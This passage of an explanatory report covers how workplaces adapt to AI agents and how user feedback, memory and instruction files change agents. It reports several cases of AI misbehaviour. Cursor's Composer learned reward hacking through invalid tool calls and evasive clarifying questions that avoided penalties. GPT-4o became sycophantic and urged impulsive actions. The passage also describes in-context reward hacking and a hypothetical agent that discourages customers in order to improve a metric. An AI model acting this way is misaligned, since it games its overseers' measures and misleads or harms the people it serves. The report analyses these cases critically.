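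Hardt also shows how to measure the influence using two rounds of retraining. The support team's $\theta$ rose by 0.1 and then by 0.025, so $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the second change to the first, is 0.25. The team would need thousands of requests per round to distinguish such small changes from noise. The method also fails if the influence varies over time, as it probably does in an office.

The biggest gap between the basic theory and a workplace is that the theory treats people as if they had no memory. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss later versions of the theory in which the past matters. The support team needs one of those versions, because juniors who spent the spring approving drafts would react differently to January's agent if the engineers brought it back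 in December. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they assumed a rule for how loan applicants would change their records in response, so the simulation doesn't show whether real applicants behave that way.

### From a fixed environment to a game

Agents act as well as forecast, and researchers usually start from a Markov decision process to describe a system that acts over many steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R$, and a discount on later rewards. The system looks for the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total reward. $P$ and $R$ stay the same whichever policy it tries.

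Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that deployment breaks this assumption. Customers, colleagues, managers and other AI systems have their own policies and revise them when they see what the agent does. The situation is then better modeled as a Markov game, in which several actors each choose a policy and the next state depends on all of their actions. Each actor's best policy now depends on the policies the others choose.

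Suppose the support agent learns from past records that customers who report a missing parcel are nearly always honest, so it refunds them at once. Some customers notice, and false reports increase. The same action in the same situation now leads to a different mix of results, so $P_\pi(s'|s,a) \neq P(s'|s,a)$. Trivedi and colleagues call this endogenous non-stationarity. "Non-stationarity" means the environment's regularities change, and "endogenous" means the system's deployment caused the change. The simpler returns policy that the company adopted in June also changed the environment, but the agent's deployment didn't cause that change.

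They define the train-test-deploy gap as the difference between a policy's performance on historical data and its performance once others have responded:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi).$$

A policy has the self-undermining property if adjusting it to do better on historical data makes it do worse in use. For example, an AI agent that handles refunds has this property if each adjustment that makes it more trusting of missing-parcel reports improves its score on last year's records but worsens its decisions this year by attracting more false reports.

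Trivedi and colleagues sort the responses into three channels. Behavioural adaptation is change in what individuals do and can do, such as drivers who navigate less well after years of using satellite navigation. Institutional adaptation is change in rules and procedures. For example, car insurers that set premiums by monitoring drivers change how people drive, which changes the data behind the premiums. Algorithmic adaptation occurs when other software responds, as when one shop's pricing program learns from another's. The channels work at different speeds, so the software can change several times before staff, let alone a legislature, have adjusted to the first version.

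### How early choices select an outcome

The support team's forecasts had only one stable point because the staff's response was weak and regular. A stronger response can produce several stable points. Suppose that for one kind of request, staff give up and settle 30% when the forecast is below 50%, but try hard and settle 70% when it is 50% or higher. If the first version of the agent forecasts 45%, staff settle 30%, and later versions forecast 30%. If the first version forecasts 55%, staff settle 70%, and later versions forecast 70%. A ten-point difference in the first forecast, perhaps caused by an unusual month in the training data, becomes a lasting forty-point difference in the share of requests settled, and the later forecasts match the records in both cases.

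In game theory, such resting places are called equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing only their own policy. The set of starting points that lead to a particular equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Trivedi and colleagues argue that deploying a powerful system can push a workplace or a market from one basin into another, and that timing, scale and interface design may affect which basin it ends up in. They measure the risk as the welfare lost in the move, and suggest measuring welfare as either everyone's total or that of the worst-off. The choice affects the result. When the support team neglects complicated requests, the total number of requests settled doesn't fall, but the rate for the worst-served customers does.

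*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with two stable outcomes. Each worker chooses whether to use AI, often by imitating others who do well. The value of working without AI equals the worker's skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. The value of working with AI is a fixed benefit, reduced by up to 0.25 as more people use AI and their results become alike.

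When the benefit of AI is 0.6 and nobody uses it, everyone is skilled and unaided work is worth about 1, so there is no reason to switch. If everyone uses AI, their work is worth only 0.35, but their unaided skill is near 0, so again nobody gains by switching. In a simplified version of the model, a population that starts without AI stays mostly without it until the benefit reaches about 0.925, then switches abruptly. It switches back only when the benefit falls to about 0.325. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. If the loss of originality outweighs the loss of skill, the hysteresis disappears and the population has only one stable outcome.

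A temporary advantage can therefore have a permanent effect. In Lambiotte (2026), *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, a period of low prices can leave a population reliant on AI after prices return to normal. Two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can also end in opposite states. People in the model copy colleagues who do well, so the outcome depends on the skill of those still working without AI. If they are the experts, others copy them and go back to working without AI. If the experts are among the AI users, those working without it do badly and nobody copies them. Both models use simple rules and assumed numbers, so they show that such traps are possible but not that any profession is in one.

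*The partial adoption trap* (2026) applies similar mathematics to AI in health care. In its model, adoption becomes half-hearted unless the share of genuine adopters starts above a tipping point. The tipping point is lower when adopters receive more of the wider benefit themselves.

People and an agent can also fail to settle on a shared convention. *NestRL* (2026) considers teams that could work well under several different conventions, such as who acts first. If the person switches to the agent's convention just as the agent switches to the person's, they still don't match.

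### Where adaptation helps the system

Trivedi and colleagues apply their argument to superintelligence, which they define as an extremely capable solver of tasks. They call a system solipsistic if its developers treated the world as fixed and other actors as part of the environment. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, and they conclude that a solipsistic system is unlikely to be cooperative. The paper is an ICML position paper, which means that it argues for a direction of research.

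Its formal content is modest. The definitions are clear and useful. The proof that every finite Markov game has an equilibrium dates from 1964. The new proposition, which comes with a sketch of a proof, gives conditions under which a policy undermines itself. It assumes that improving the policy directly raises performance in use, but also causes other people to react in ways that lower it. If the reactions are large enough, performance falls overall. This is correct, but it depends mostly on the assumption that other people's adaptation harms the system.

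The support team's forecasts show what happens without that assumption. A model with $\theta = 0.1$ has an expected error of 0.24 on records from before the agent arrived, and 0.235 after staff react to its forecasts. The train-test-deploy gap is negative, meaning the agent does better in use than on historical data, because staff have made its forecasts truer. Under the reversed policy, where staff help the doubtful cases, the error in use is 0.245. Here the agent does undermine itself, because as training raises $\theta$ from 0.067 to 0.1, its score on the old records improves but its score in use gets worse, although customers with complicated requests are better off.

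Several examples in the paper's appendix also mostly show adaptation that helps the system, or its owner, at someone else's expense, though Trivedi and colleagues treat them as evidence of the train-test-deploy gap. People who accept a phone's suggested words write more uniform text, which should make their next word easier to predict. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high benefit the companies that deployed them and harm customers. The support staff who reworded rambling messages also made the agent's job easier. Self-undermining is more plausible where the other actors lose when the system succeeds, as with tax evaders or spammers.

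The paper opens with an invented illustration, set in 2027, in which rival booking agents make phantom reservations until fully booked restaurants are half empty. Trivedi and colleagues also expect more capable systems to provoke larger reactions, which is reasonable when there is more to gain by reacting, but they don't measure this.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system could not predict how people will adapt to it, because people react to being predicted, their reactions can combine in too many ways to calculate, and a large deployment creates situations with no precedent. They add that people in an open society are entitled to contest decisions, however accurate the predictions behind them. The point about people reacting is weaker than it looks, since Simon's drawing shows that some forecast can stay accurate after people react to it. But finding that forecast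 requires knowing how people will respond, and there is no record of how they respond to an agent that has not yet been deployed.

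## How workplaces reorganise around agents

The most detailed accounts of how people respond to deployed agents come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it published two studies of its own staff and one study of its customers. Together they suggest a rough order of events. People trust the agent with more of their work, output rises, and checking it becomes the slowest step. Staff then spend more of their time managing agents and put their work into forms that agents can read. Eventually the company changes its roles and hiring. None of the studies followed one team through every stage, so this order is partly pieced together from different groups of people.

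### From small errands to whole tasks

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and examined logs from its coding agent, Claude Code. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. Many interviewees had started with simple tasks and given Claude harder ones as its results proved reliable. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and now even on the daily commute. Interviewees preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, boring, or not worth doing carefully.

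The logs are consistent with the interviews. Within six months, the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20. Building new features rose from 14% to 37% of its use, and design and planning from 1% to 10%. Models were improving at the same time, so it is unclear from the logs how much of the change came from greater trust and how much from greater ability.

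Engineers used Claude widely but rarely let it work unsupervised. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking and others to mean light oversight, but on either reading most of the assisted work still needed a person's attention.

Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. Examples include dashboards, documentation and small repairs that nobody had found time for. Such work gives people more to check without replacing any of their existing tasks. A company also can't judge the agent by hours saved on this work, since nobody would have spent those hours.

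These numbers depend on people's own estimates of what they would have done without Claude. Anthropic recruited respondents through internal channels and direct outreach, which may have favoured enthusiasts. It also acknowledged that developers in a trial by METR had overestimated how much AI sped them up. Some respondents reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code. However, engineers completed 67% more code changes per day once the company adopted Claude Code, a measure that does not depend on their own estimates.

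### The checking bottleneck

A year later the company's agents were doing far more work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers counted sessions employees had started themselves, added the time of any subordinate agents, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. An employee who sets ten agents running for an hour therefore adds ten agent hours, whether or not the agents produce anything useful.

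Output rose too. Engineers made about five times as many commits, or saved changes to code, in August as in December 2025. The company had tripled in size within a year and its revenue had risen sharply, so Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the agents' effect by comparing 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not. They compared each engineer's output with that engineer's earlier output and subtracted changes common to everyone in the same month. Engineers added much more code after they took up agents. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers chose when to start. Some may have started because they were about to begin a big coding project, which would probably have increased their output even without agents.

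The researchers also compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. People deleted or reversed the two kinds equally often. This is reassuring, but engineers may have kept the hardest code for themselves, and the main test covered only deletions within 90 days, so it would miss any fault that took longer to notice.

Agents may write too much for people to check it all. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long it would take to read everything the agents wrote at 250 words per minute, and Lorin Hochstein, who blogs about software and complex systems, discusses the results in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026). One week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the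 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every word, because much of what an agent writes is intermediate and engineers can test code by running it. But with this much output, a person cannot use the simplest form of oversight, which is to read everything before approving it.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person.

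A simple model of a queue explains how agents can be idle while people are overworked. Suppose an agent works on a task for $w$ minutes, and its supervisor then needs $r$ minutes to check the result and set the next task. A supervisor with $n$ agents can complete at most

$$T = \min\left(\frac{n}{w+r},\ \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

tasks per minute. If $w$ is 10 and $r$ is 5, three agents are enough to occupy the supervisor fully, and they complete 12 tasks an hour. Ten agents also complete 12 tasks an hour. Each of them works for 10 minutes out of every 50 and spends the other 40 waiting for the supervisor or receiving attention. These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's 80%, as many others would.

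If a new model then does each task in 5 minutes instead of 10, the ten agents still complete 12 tasks an hour, and the share of time they spend waiting rises to 90%. This is Gwern's point about the limits of human review, applied to a person with many agents. It also means a high waiting share isn't necessarily a problem. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the example, the supervisor could switch off seven of the ten agents, and the other three would still complete 12 tasks an hour.

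To get more done, the supervisor has to check faster or check less. Checking only every second result would double the limit to 24 tasks an hour, but any faults in the unchecked half would get through. Many of Anthropic's employees have instead turned to building tools that make checking faster.

### Managing agents as a job

Meta-work is the work of directing, watching and checking agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. Employees wrote plans for groups of agents, set one agent to review another's output, and gave agents performance reviews. One employee built an agent to sort requests from other agents.

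The result fits the central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that dates from the early 1980s. As Hochstein describes it, new automation changes the kind of work people do, and some of the work is new. He also explains why managing agents can be so tiring. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and urgent problems in the same tone, like a child who treats an unopened juice box as an emergency. A human colleague would usually check first whether the engineer was busy. Hochstein connects this with an older paper by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who argued that a machine needs some model of the people around it to be a good team member.

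The 22% comes from an automatic classifier that read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats and decided whether each concerned meta-work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on a Guardian article, wrongly describes it as the share of their time that employees spend managing agents. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the rise from 10% to 22%, but a single line is not much to judge a session by. The figure also leaves out anything done away from Claude, such as a meeting about what the agents should do next.

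Some of that other work may be hard to see. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab held two workshops in July 2026, one of them for mid-level professionals whose job was to introduce AI to their teams. Husler reports in *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women* that AI had created new tasks that employers tended not to recognise. Two workshops are too few to establish who does most of this work across the economy, but they suggest that a company that counts only its agents' sessions will underestimate how much staff time the agents require.

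### Writing things down for the agents

Unrecorded conversations cause more trouble as agents do more work, because an agent can't use a decision that nobody wrote down. If two people agree on a new price in a corridor and an agent drafts the contract from the company's written records, the draft will be wrong, and somebody will have to find out why. At Anthropic, where agents read staff chats and schedule meetings, work done in unlogged meetings and private messages had become "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", according to the October study.

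The support team that reworded customers' messages made a similar adjustment, but only to the requests it passed to its agent. A company-wide preference for written records also affects people who never use an agent, because their colleagues' agents need a record of what they decided. The practice has spread beyond Anthropic. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information.

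Managers can search the same records that agents can read. At companies that use Claude, some managers used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to question staff about drops in efficiency. Workers therefore have a reason to move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and the agents would then have less information about the matters people disagree on.

The median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase came from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion.

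### New jobs and fewer juniors

One of Anthropic's product design teams used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings users see when they open Claude. In spring 2026 the team started using AI to write them. Its members then moved to writing prompts for Claude and creating evaluations, which are tests that score a model's output. Their new work presumably changes Claude in turn, since developers use prompts and evaluations to change how a model behaves.

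Claude made this job's old tasks unnecessary, but people at Anthropic chose the new ones. They could because the company controls both the team and the product. A hotel chain whose agent writes its room descriptions has no model of its own to evaluate and may need only one or two people to write prompts. Its copywriters would have to take work much less like their old jobs, or leave.

Anthropic employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. The company says it has tried to identify threatened jobs and reassign the people in them.

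From early 2025 to mid-2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. Their shares barely changed in non-technical departments. About a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they had reduced hiring because of AI. Interviewers began to put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise.

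These percentages are shares of a fast-growing workforce. If the technical staff tripled along with the company, the number of juniors doubled even though their share fell by a third. A young company that suddenly has money may also prefer experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. The managers' explanations are therefore better evidence than the percentages, though managers at an AI company may be quick to credit AI.

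Evidence from other employers points the same way. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After allowing for shocks to individual firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. Payroll records don't show whether the firms had reorganised their work or had simply stopped replacing juniors who left. Hochstein finds the trend depressing because senior engineers all start as juniors.

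### What Anthropic's customers said

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, ranging from century-old manufacturers and law firms to start-ups built around AI. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. One approach was to move people towards tasks that AI could not yet do (Cawley, *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, 2026). Managers who do this may have to move people again whenever a better model comes out.

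Huxiu's Chinese account of the interviews, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), reports that two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, nine had cut outsourcing, and only two had abolished jobs and laid people off. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest.

One executive found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Their secrecy is understandable, but it prevents the company from learning which uses of AI work, and managers from reorganising jobs around the time saved.

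Checking also became a bottleneck at these companies, and some employees passed the work on to their colleagues. A heavy user would generate seven pages of instructions in moments and send them to the IT team, who then had to work out what they meant. Staff called this a "Claude grenade". It raised the sender's output but lowered the recipients'. Measures of individual productivity would show the sender's gain, and would probably make the recipients' loss look like their own fault.

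Software that staff build for themselves can cause a similar problem. Agents have made applications much cheaper to build, but people will soon stop using an application that nobody maintains. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built an application to monitor filtration rates and knew it was written in Python only because Claude said so. Somebody has to maintain such a program when the inspector leaves or the plant changes its equipment. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard this way but decided against it after adding up the costs.

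Anthropic benefits when companies reorganise around Claude, because they are then likely to keep paying for it. Its researchers chose a varied set of customers, not a representative sample of businesses, and so left out companies that had tried Claude and given it up. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because managers may reorganise around uses that have already proved valuable. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the October study, which came out when the newspaper thought Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. However, the study's stories about grenades and dog walks would have been of little use to a company that wanted only publicity.

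Most businesses are far from this stage. Only a quarter of US businesses used AI at all, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Comparisons with earlier years need care because a change in how the Bureau asks about AI sharply raised the share of firms that reported using it, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). Adoption has moved faster in programming. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, according to a separate analysis by Anthropic.

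### A randomised trial with smaller effects

The best-designed study of AI in ordinary offices found much less change. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts text, summarises emails and answers questions about meetings. The researchers used software logs to compare how the two groups spent their time over six months. Because the choice was random, enthusiasm for AI can't explain the difference between the groups, as it might in Anthropic's studies.

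Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without. Many of them hardly used Copilot, so the researchers also estimated the effect on people who became regular users because of the licence, using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They spent an estimated 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction. That estimate is right only if a licence did nothing for people who used Copilot less often, so the 1.3-hour figure is safer to rely on. Regular users also seemed to finish documents somewhat faster.

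Little else changed. Copilot was most popular in video meetings, yet its users spent as long in meetings as before. They didn't write significantly more documents, and Dillon and colleagues found no sign that they had taken on new responsibilities. One person can change how they answer email without asking anybody, but they need other people's agreement to shorten a meeting or hand part of their job to a colleague.

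The trial gave teams little chance to reorganise. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the median participant had one close colleague with access. Participants with more such colleagues behaved much like the rest, which suggests that spreading licences around a team is not enough to make it reorganise. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, so a vendor had an interest in this study's results too, although the missing effects do not favour it.

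### Who can change the workflow

In one study of Copilot, the firm people worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use, more than anything else the researchers measured. Their own earlier work habits explained 12%. Participants with a licence used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at another. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an analysis of more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found that meeting time rose significantly at some firms and fell significantly at just as many, so an average close to zero can hide real changes in opposite directions. Training and management could plausibly explain these differences between firms, but neither study measured them.

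Open-source programmers are a useful comparison because they have much more freedom to choose their tasks. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann et al., 2024) studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub gave free access to developers above a certain threshold, so the study compared developers just above it with otherwise similar developers just below. Those with access shifted towards coding and away from project management, and worked more on their own. The tool only made suggestions, but its users could rearrange their own work without a manager's approval.

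One explanation for the different results is authority over the workflow, and the other is whether the tool acts or only suggests. Someone who receives a suggested reply still has to read it, decide and press send, so the job changes little. Once an agent can complete the task, the company has to decide who checks its work, what the person does instead and whether to hire another employee. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a related pattern, with employment changes concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it.

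| Setting | Who could change the workflow | What the tool did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues' trial | Mostly managers, who had few licences to plan around | Drafted and summarised | Time on email |
| Open-source developers with GitHub Copilot | The developers, for their own tasks | Suggested code | More coding, less project management |
| Staff experiments at Anthropic's customers | Staff, within their own jobs | Built working software | New applications, with nobody sure to maintain them |
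| Anthropic itself | The company, which also makes the agent | Completed tasks | Checking, records, roles and hiring |

In the staff experiments, the tool could act, but the people using it had little authority. The inspector could build a program without permission but could not assign anyone to maintain it. Capable agents used by such employees may change many individual jobs without changing the organisation.

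No study has varied authority and the tool's freedom to act separately, and the settings were also studied at different times. Dillon and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and models could do far more by 2026. That must explain some of the gap between the Dillon results and Anthropic's, but it can't explain all of it, because open-source developers used GitHub Copilot, a tool of the same early generation as the one in the office trial, to change what they worked on.

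## How agents are changed by the people who use them

Anthropic's product designers write prompts and evaluations for Claude in order to change it, but most people change an agent without meaning to. They correct a draft, click a thumbs-up or add a line to a file to avoid repeating themselves, and some of this affects how the agent behaves next time. The table lists the main ways people change agents. "Weights" are the numbers inside a model that developers adjust in training and that determine its output.

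| Route | What is stored | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The messages so far | The user | Start a new conversation |
| Stored memory | Facts and preferences from past use | The user, in part | Delete every copy |
| Instruction files and skills (reusable written procedures) | Rules, commands and project knowledge | Anyone with access to the files | Restore an earlier version |
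| Tuning on accepted or rejected work | New weights | The developer, mostly by testing | Return to earlier weights and lose later gains |
| Retraining on data that includes AI output | New weights, plus the text itself | Nobody, completely | Retrain, though the text stays in circulation |
| Developers' choice of versions | The chosen version and its test results | The developer | Bring back an old version, if the developer kept it |

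### Conversations and memories

A correction works within a conversation because the model reads the earlier messages before each reply. In a long session, the correction can disappear without warning. Claude Code, for example, compacts long conversations by replacing the full text with a summary. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the software then reloads the project's main instruction file, but loses any instruction that the user gave only in conversation.

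An agent's behaviour can also drift during use because the results of each action become input to the next. In 2024 Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt described in-context reward hacking, in which a language model pursuing an objective during use causes harmful side effects. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a repeated deployment loop in which the model over-optimises the objective. Models have improved a lot since then, but the mechanism needs only a measured goal and repeated feedback.

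If the support team's agent could see how many customers wrote back after each batch of replies, and was told to reduce that number, it might word each batch more discouragingly than the last. Fewer customers would write back, and some of those who stopped would still be missing their parcels. The agent would lose the habit when the session ended, but those customers would already have given up.

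Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and details the user has asked it to remember. A background process called "dreaming" picks out useful information from past chats, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI put the system's factual recall at 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier.

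Users can see only part of what ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary they can read leaves some things out, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that influenced it. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, so someone who wants ChatGPT to forget an old job may have to delete the memory, the original chat and any file that mentions the job. On personal accounts, OpenAI may train models on chats and remembered information if the user has left a setting on. Deleting a memory afterwards would not change a model already trained on it.

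### Instruction files that keep growing

Programmers often write down what they want coding agents to know in a text file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub and found such files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions were 818 words long, and 81.8% of projects with instructions had edited them since creating them.

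Anyone with access to the project can read these instruction files, see who added each line and restore an older version. Deciding whether to remove a line is harder. Zarzycki, who used AI models to label the instructions, found that 74% of directives gave no reason and that only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their directives. A maintainer who finds "always run the slow tests first" with no explanation can't tell whether the rule prevents a serious failure or was added after a minor problem.

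*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 agent instruction files and found frequent small additions and few deletions, so the files grow. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) describes a problem it calls "catastrophic remembering", in which occasional failures prompt new rules, the rules pile up, and the model gets rapidly worse at following them.

Old lines in an instruction file can also become false. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a line such as "Use print() for progress messages", though worded as a command, describes the code as it was when somebody wrote the line. If the programmers later adopt another method, the agent may continue with the old one. Claude Code introduces the file with a statement that the file's instructions override default behaviour, but the model sees the current code only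 when the agent opens it.

How much the files help is uncertain. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites one experiment that associated AGENTS.md with faster runs and less output, and another in which instruction files raised costs and generally did not improve success. A file also can't guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, because the model receives them as text to take into account. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* therefore recommends permission rules for anything that must be enforced.

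Agents now help write their own instructions. Zarzycki found marks of a coding agent on 24.5% of 106,279 changes to agents' instruction files. The true share is probably higher because some tools leave no mark, though a mark doesn't show which words the agent wrote. Microsoft's *Sico*, an open-source platform for building agents, automates the process. It extracts successful strategies and recurring mistakes from records of completed tasks and puts them in a playbook for the agent's next run. Developers can also use these records to train the model.

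### Training on what users accept

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses customers' responses to train its coding model Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's work with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely and tests the result. If the tests show no significant decline, customers get the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

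Cursor can deploy a model, collect users' reactions and retrain it in an afternoon. This speed helps because the training works best on responses to the current version. For Tab, an earlier model that makes suggestions as people write code, Cursor explained that it had to deploy each new version to users to get fresh data for the next training step.

In a trial with customers, the trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure.

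The training also produced two unwanted behaviors. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to open a file. Composer wasn't penalized for these requests, so it learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed the second problem while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

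Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because customers want working code. This depends on customers noticing the tricks. An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody looked at it again, and a measure of how long edits last can't distinguish the two.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that had made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model had not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which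 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. It completed the release on a Friday and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and restoring the old model couldn't undo anything they had done on the new one's advice.

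OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode is better evidence of how developers choose which version to keep. The ratings and the trial both depended largely on whether people liked a reply soon after reading it, so the trial was a poor way to detect any fault the ratings had caused. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trial results looked good.

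People had also changed how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that many more of them were asking it for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery does more harm when people ask for this kind of advice, such as whether to stop taking medicine, than when they ask for help with the title of a poem.

### Microsoft's survey of self-improving agents

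*Agentic Evolution* (Microsoft's Sico Team, 2026) surveys roughly 300 papers on how agents improve and sorts them by what changes in the agent, how the change becomes lasting, and what selects the changes that survive. At Cursor, the model's weights change, training makes the change last, and customers' responses determine which changes survive. With an instruction file, the text changes, somebody saves it, and a maintainer decides what stays.

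The team found that the kinds of failure depend on how a change becomes lasting, rather than on which part of the agent changes. The available methods depend on whether what is being changed comes in separate pieces, whether anyone can check the results, and who has the infrastructure. For example, a company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but can edit the files the model reads.

Agents that improve without human help get their strongest results when an automatic check gives a definite answer and is independent of the agent. For example, a test can show whether a sorting program puts a list in order, but the test isn't independent if the agent also writes it. When agents rely on their own assessments or on a stand-in for the real goal, their gains shrink over repeated rounds and can turn into losses.

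Where no such check exists, the survey suggests that reliable improvement depends on people. But people give little feedback, and the agent may already have changed their judgement. The team also reviewed nearly 100 studies of people and found that ordinary AI use can weaken people's ability to evaluate work independently, though the effect varies with the task and the system's design.

Human feedback is therefore endogenous, meaning that the process it guides also changes the feedback. In the earlier co-evolution notation, current systems treat feedback as part of $X_t$ (outside events) when it belongs to $H_t$ (people's habits and skills). The support team's engineers made this mistake when they tuned the agent on approvals from a junior who lacked practice because of the agent.

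The survey compares results from different papers, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the check on the same task. Tasks with definite answers may be easier to improve at. The team also builds Microsoft's Sico platform, in which human operators supervise and correct agents, so the conclusion that agents need people suits its product. Still, the claim about feedback doesn't depend on all 300 papers, because it follows whenever people learn what good work looks like partly from the agent they are judging.

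### When models and people learn from each other

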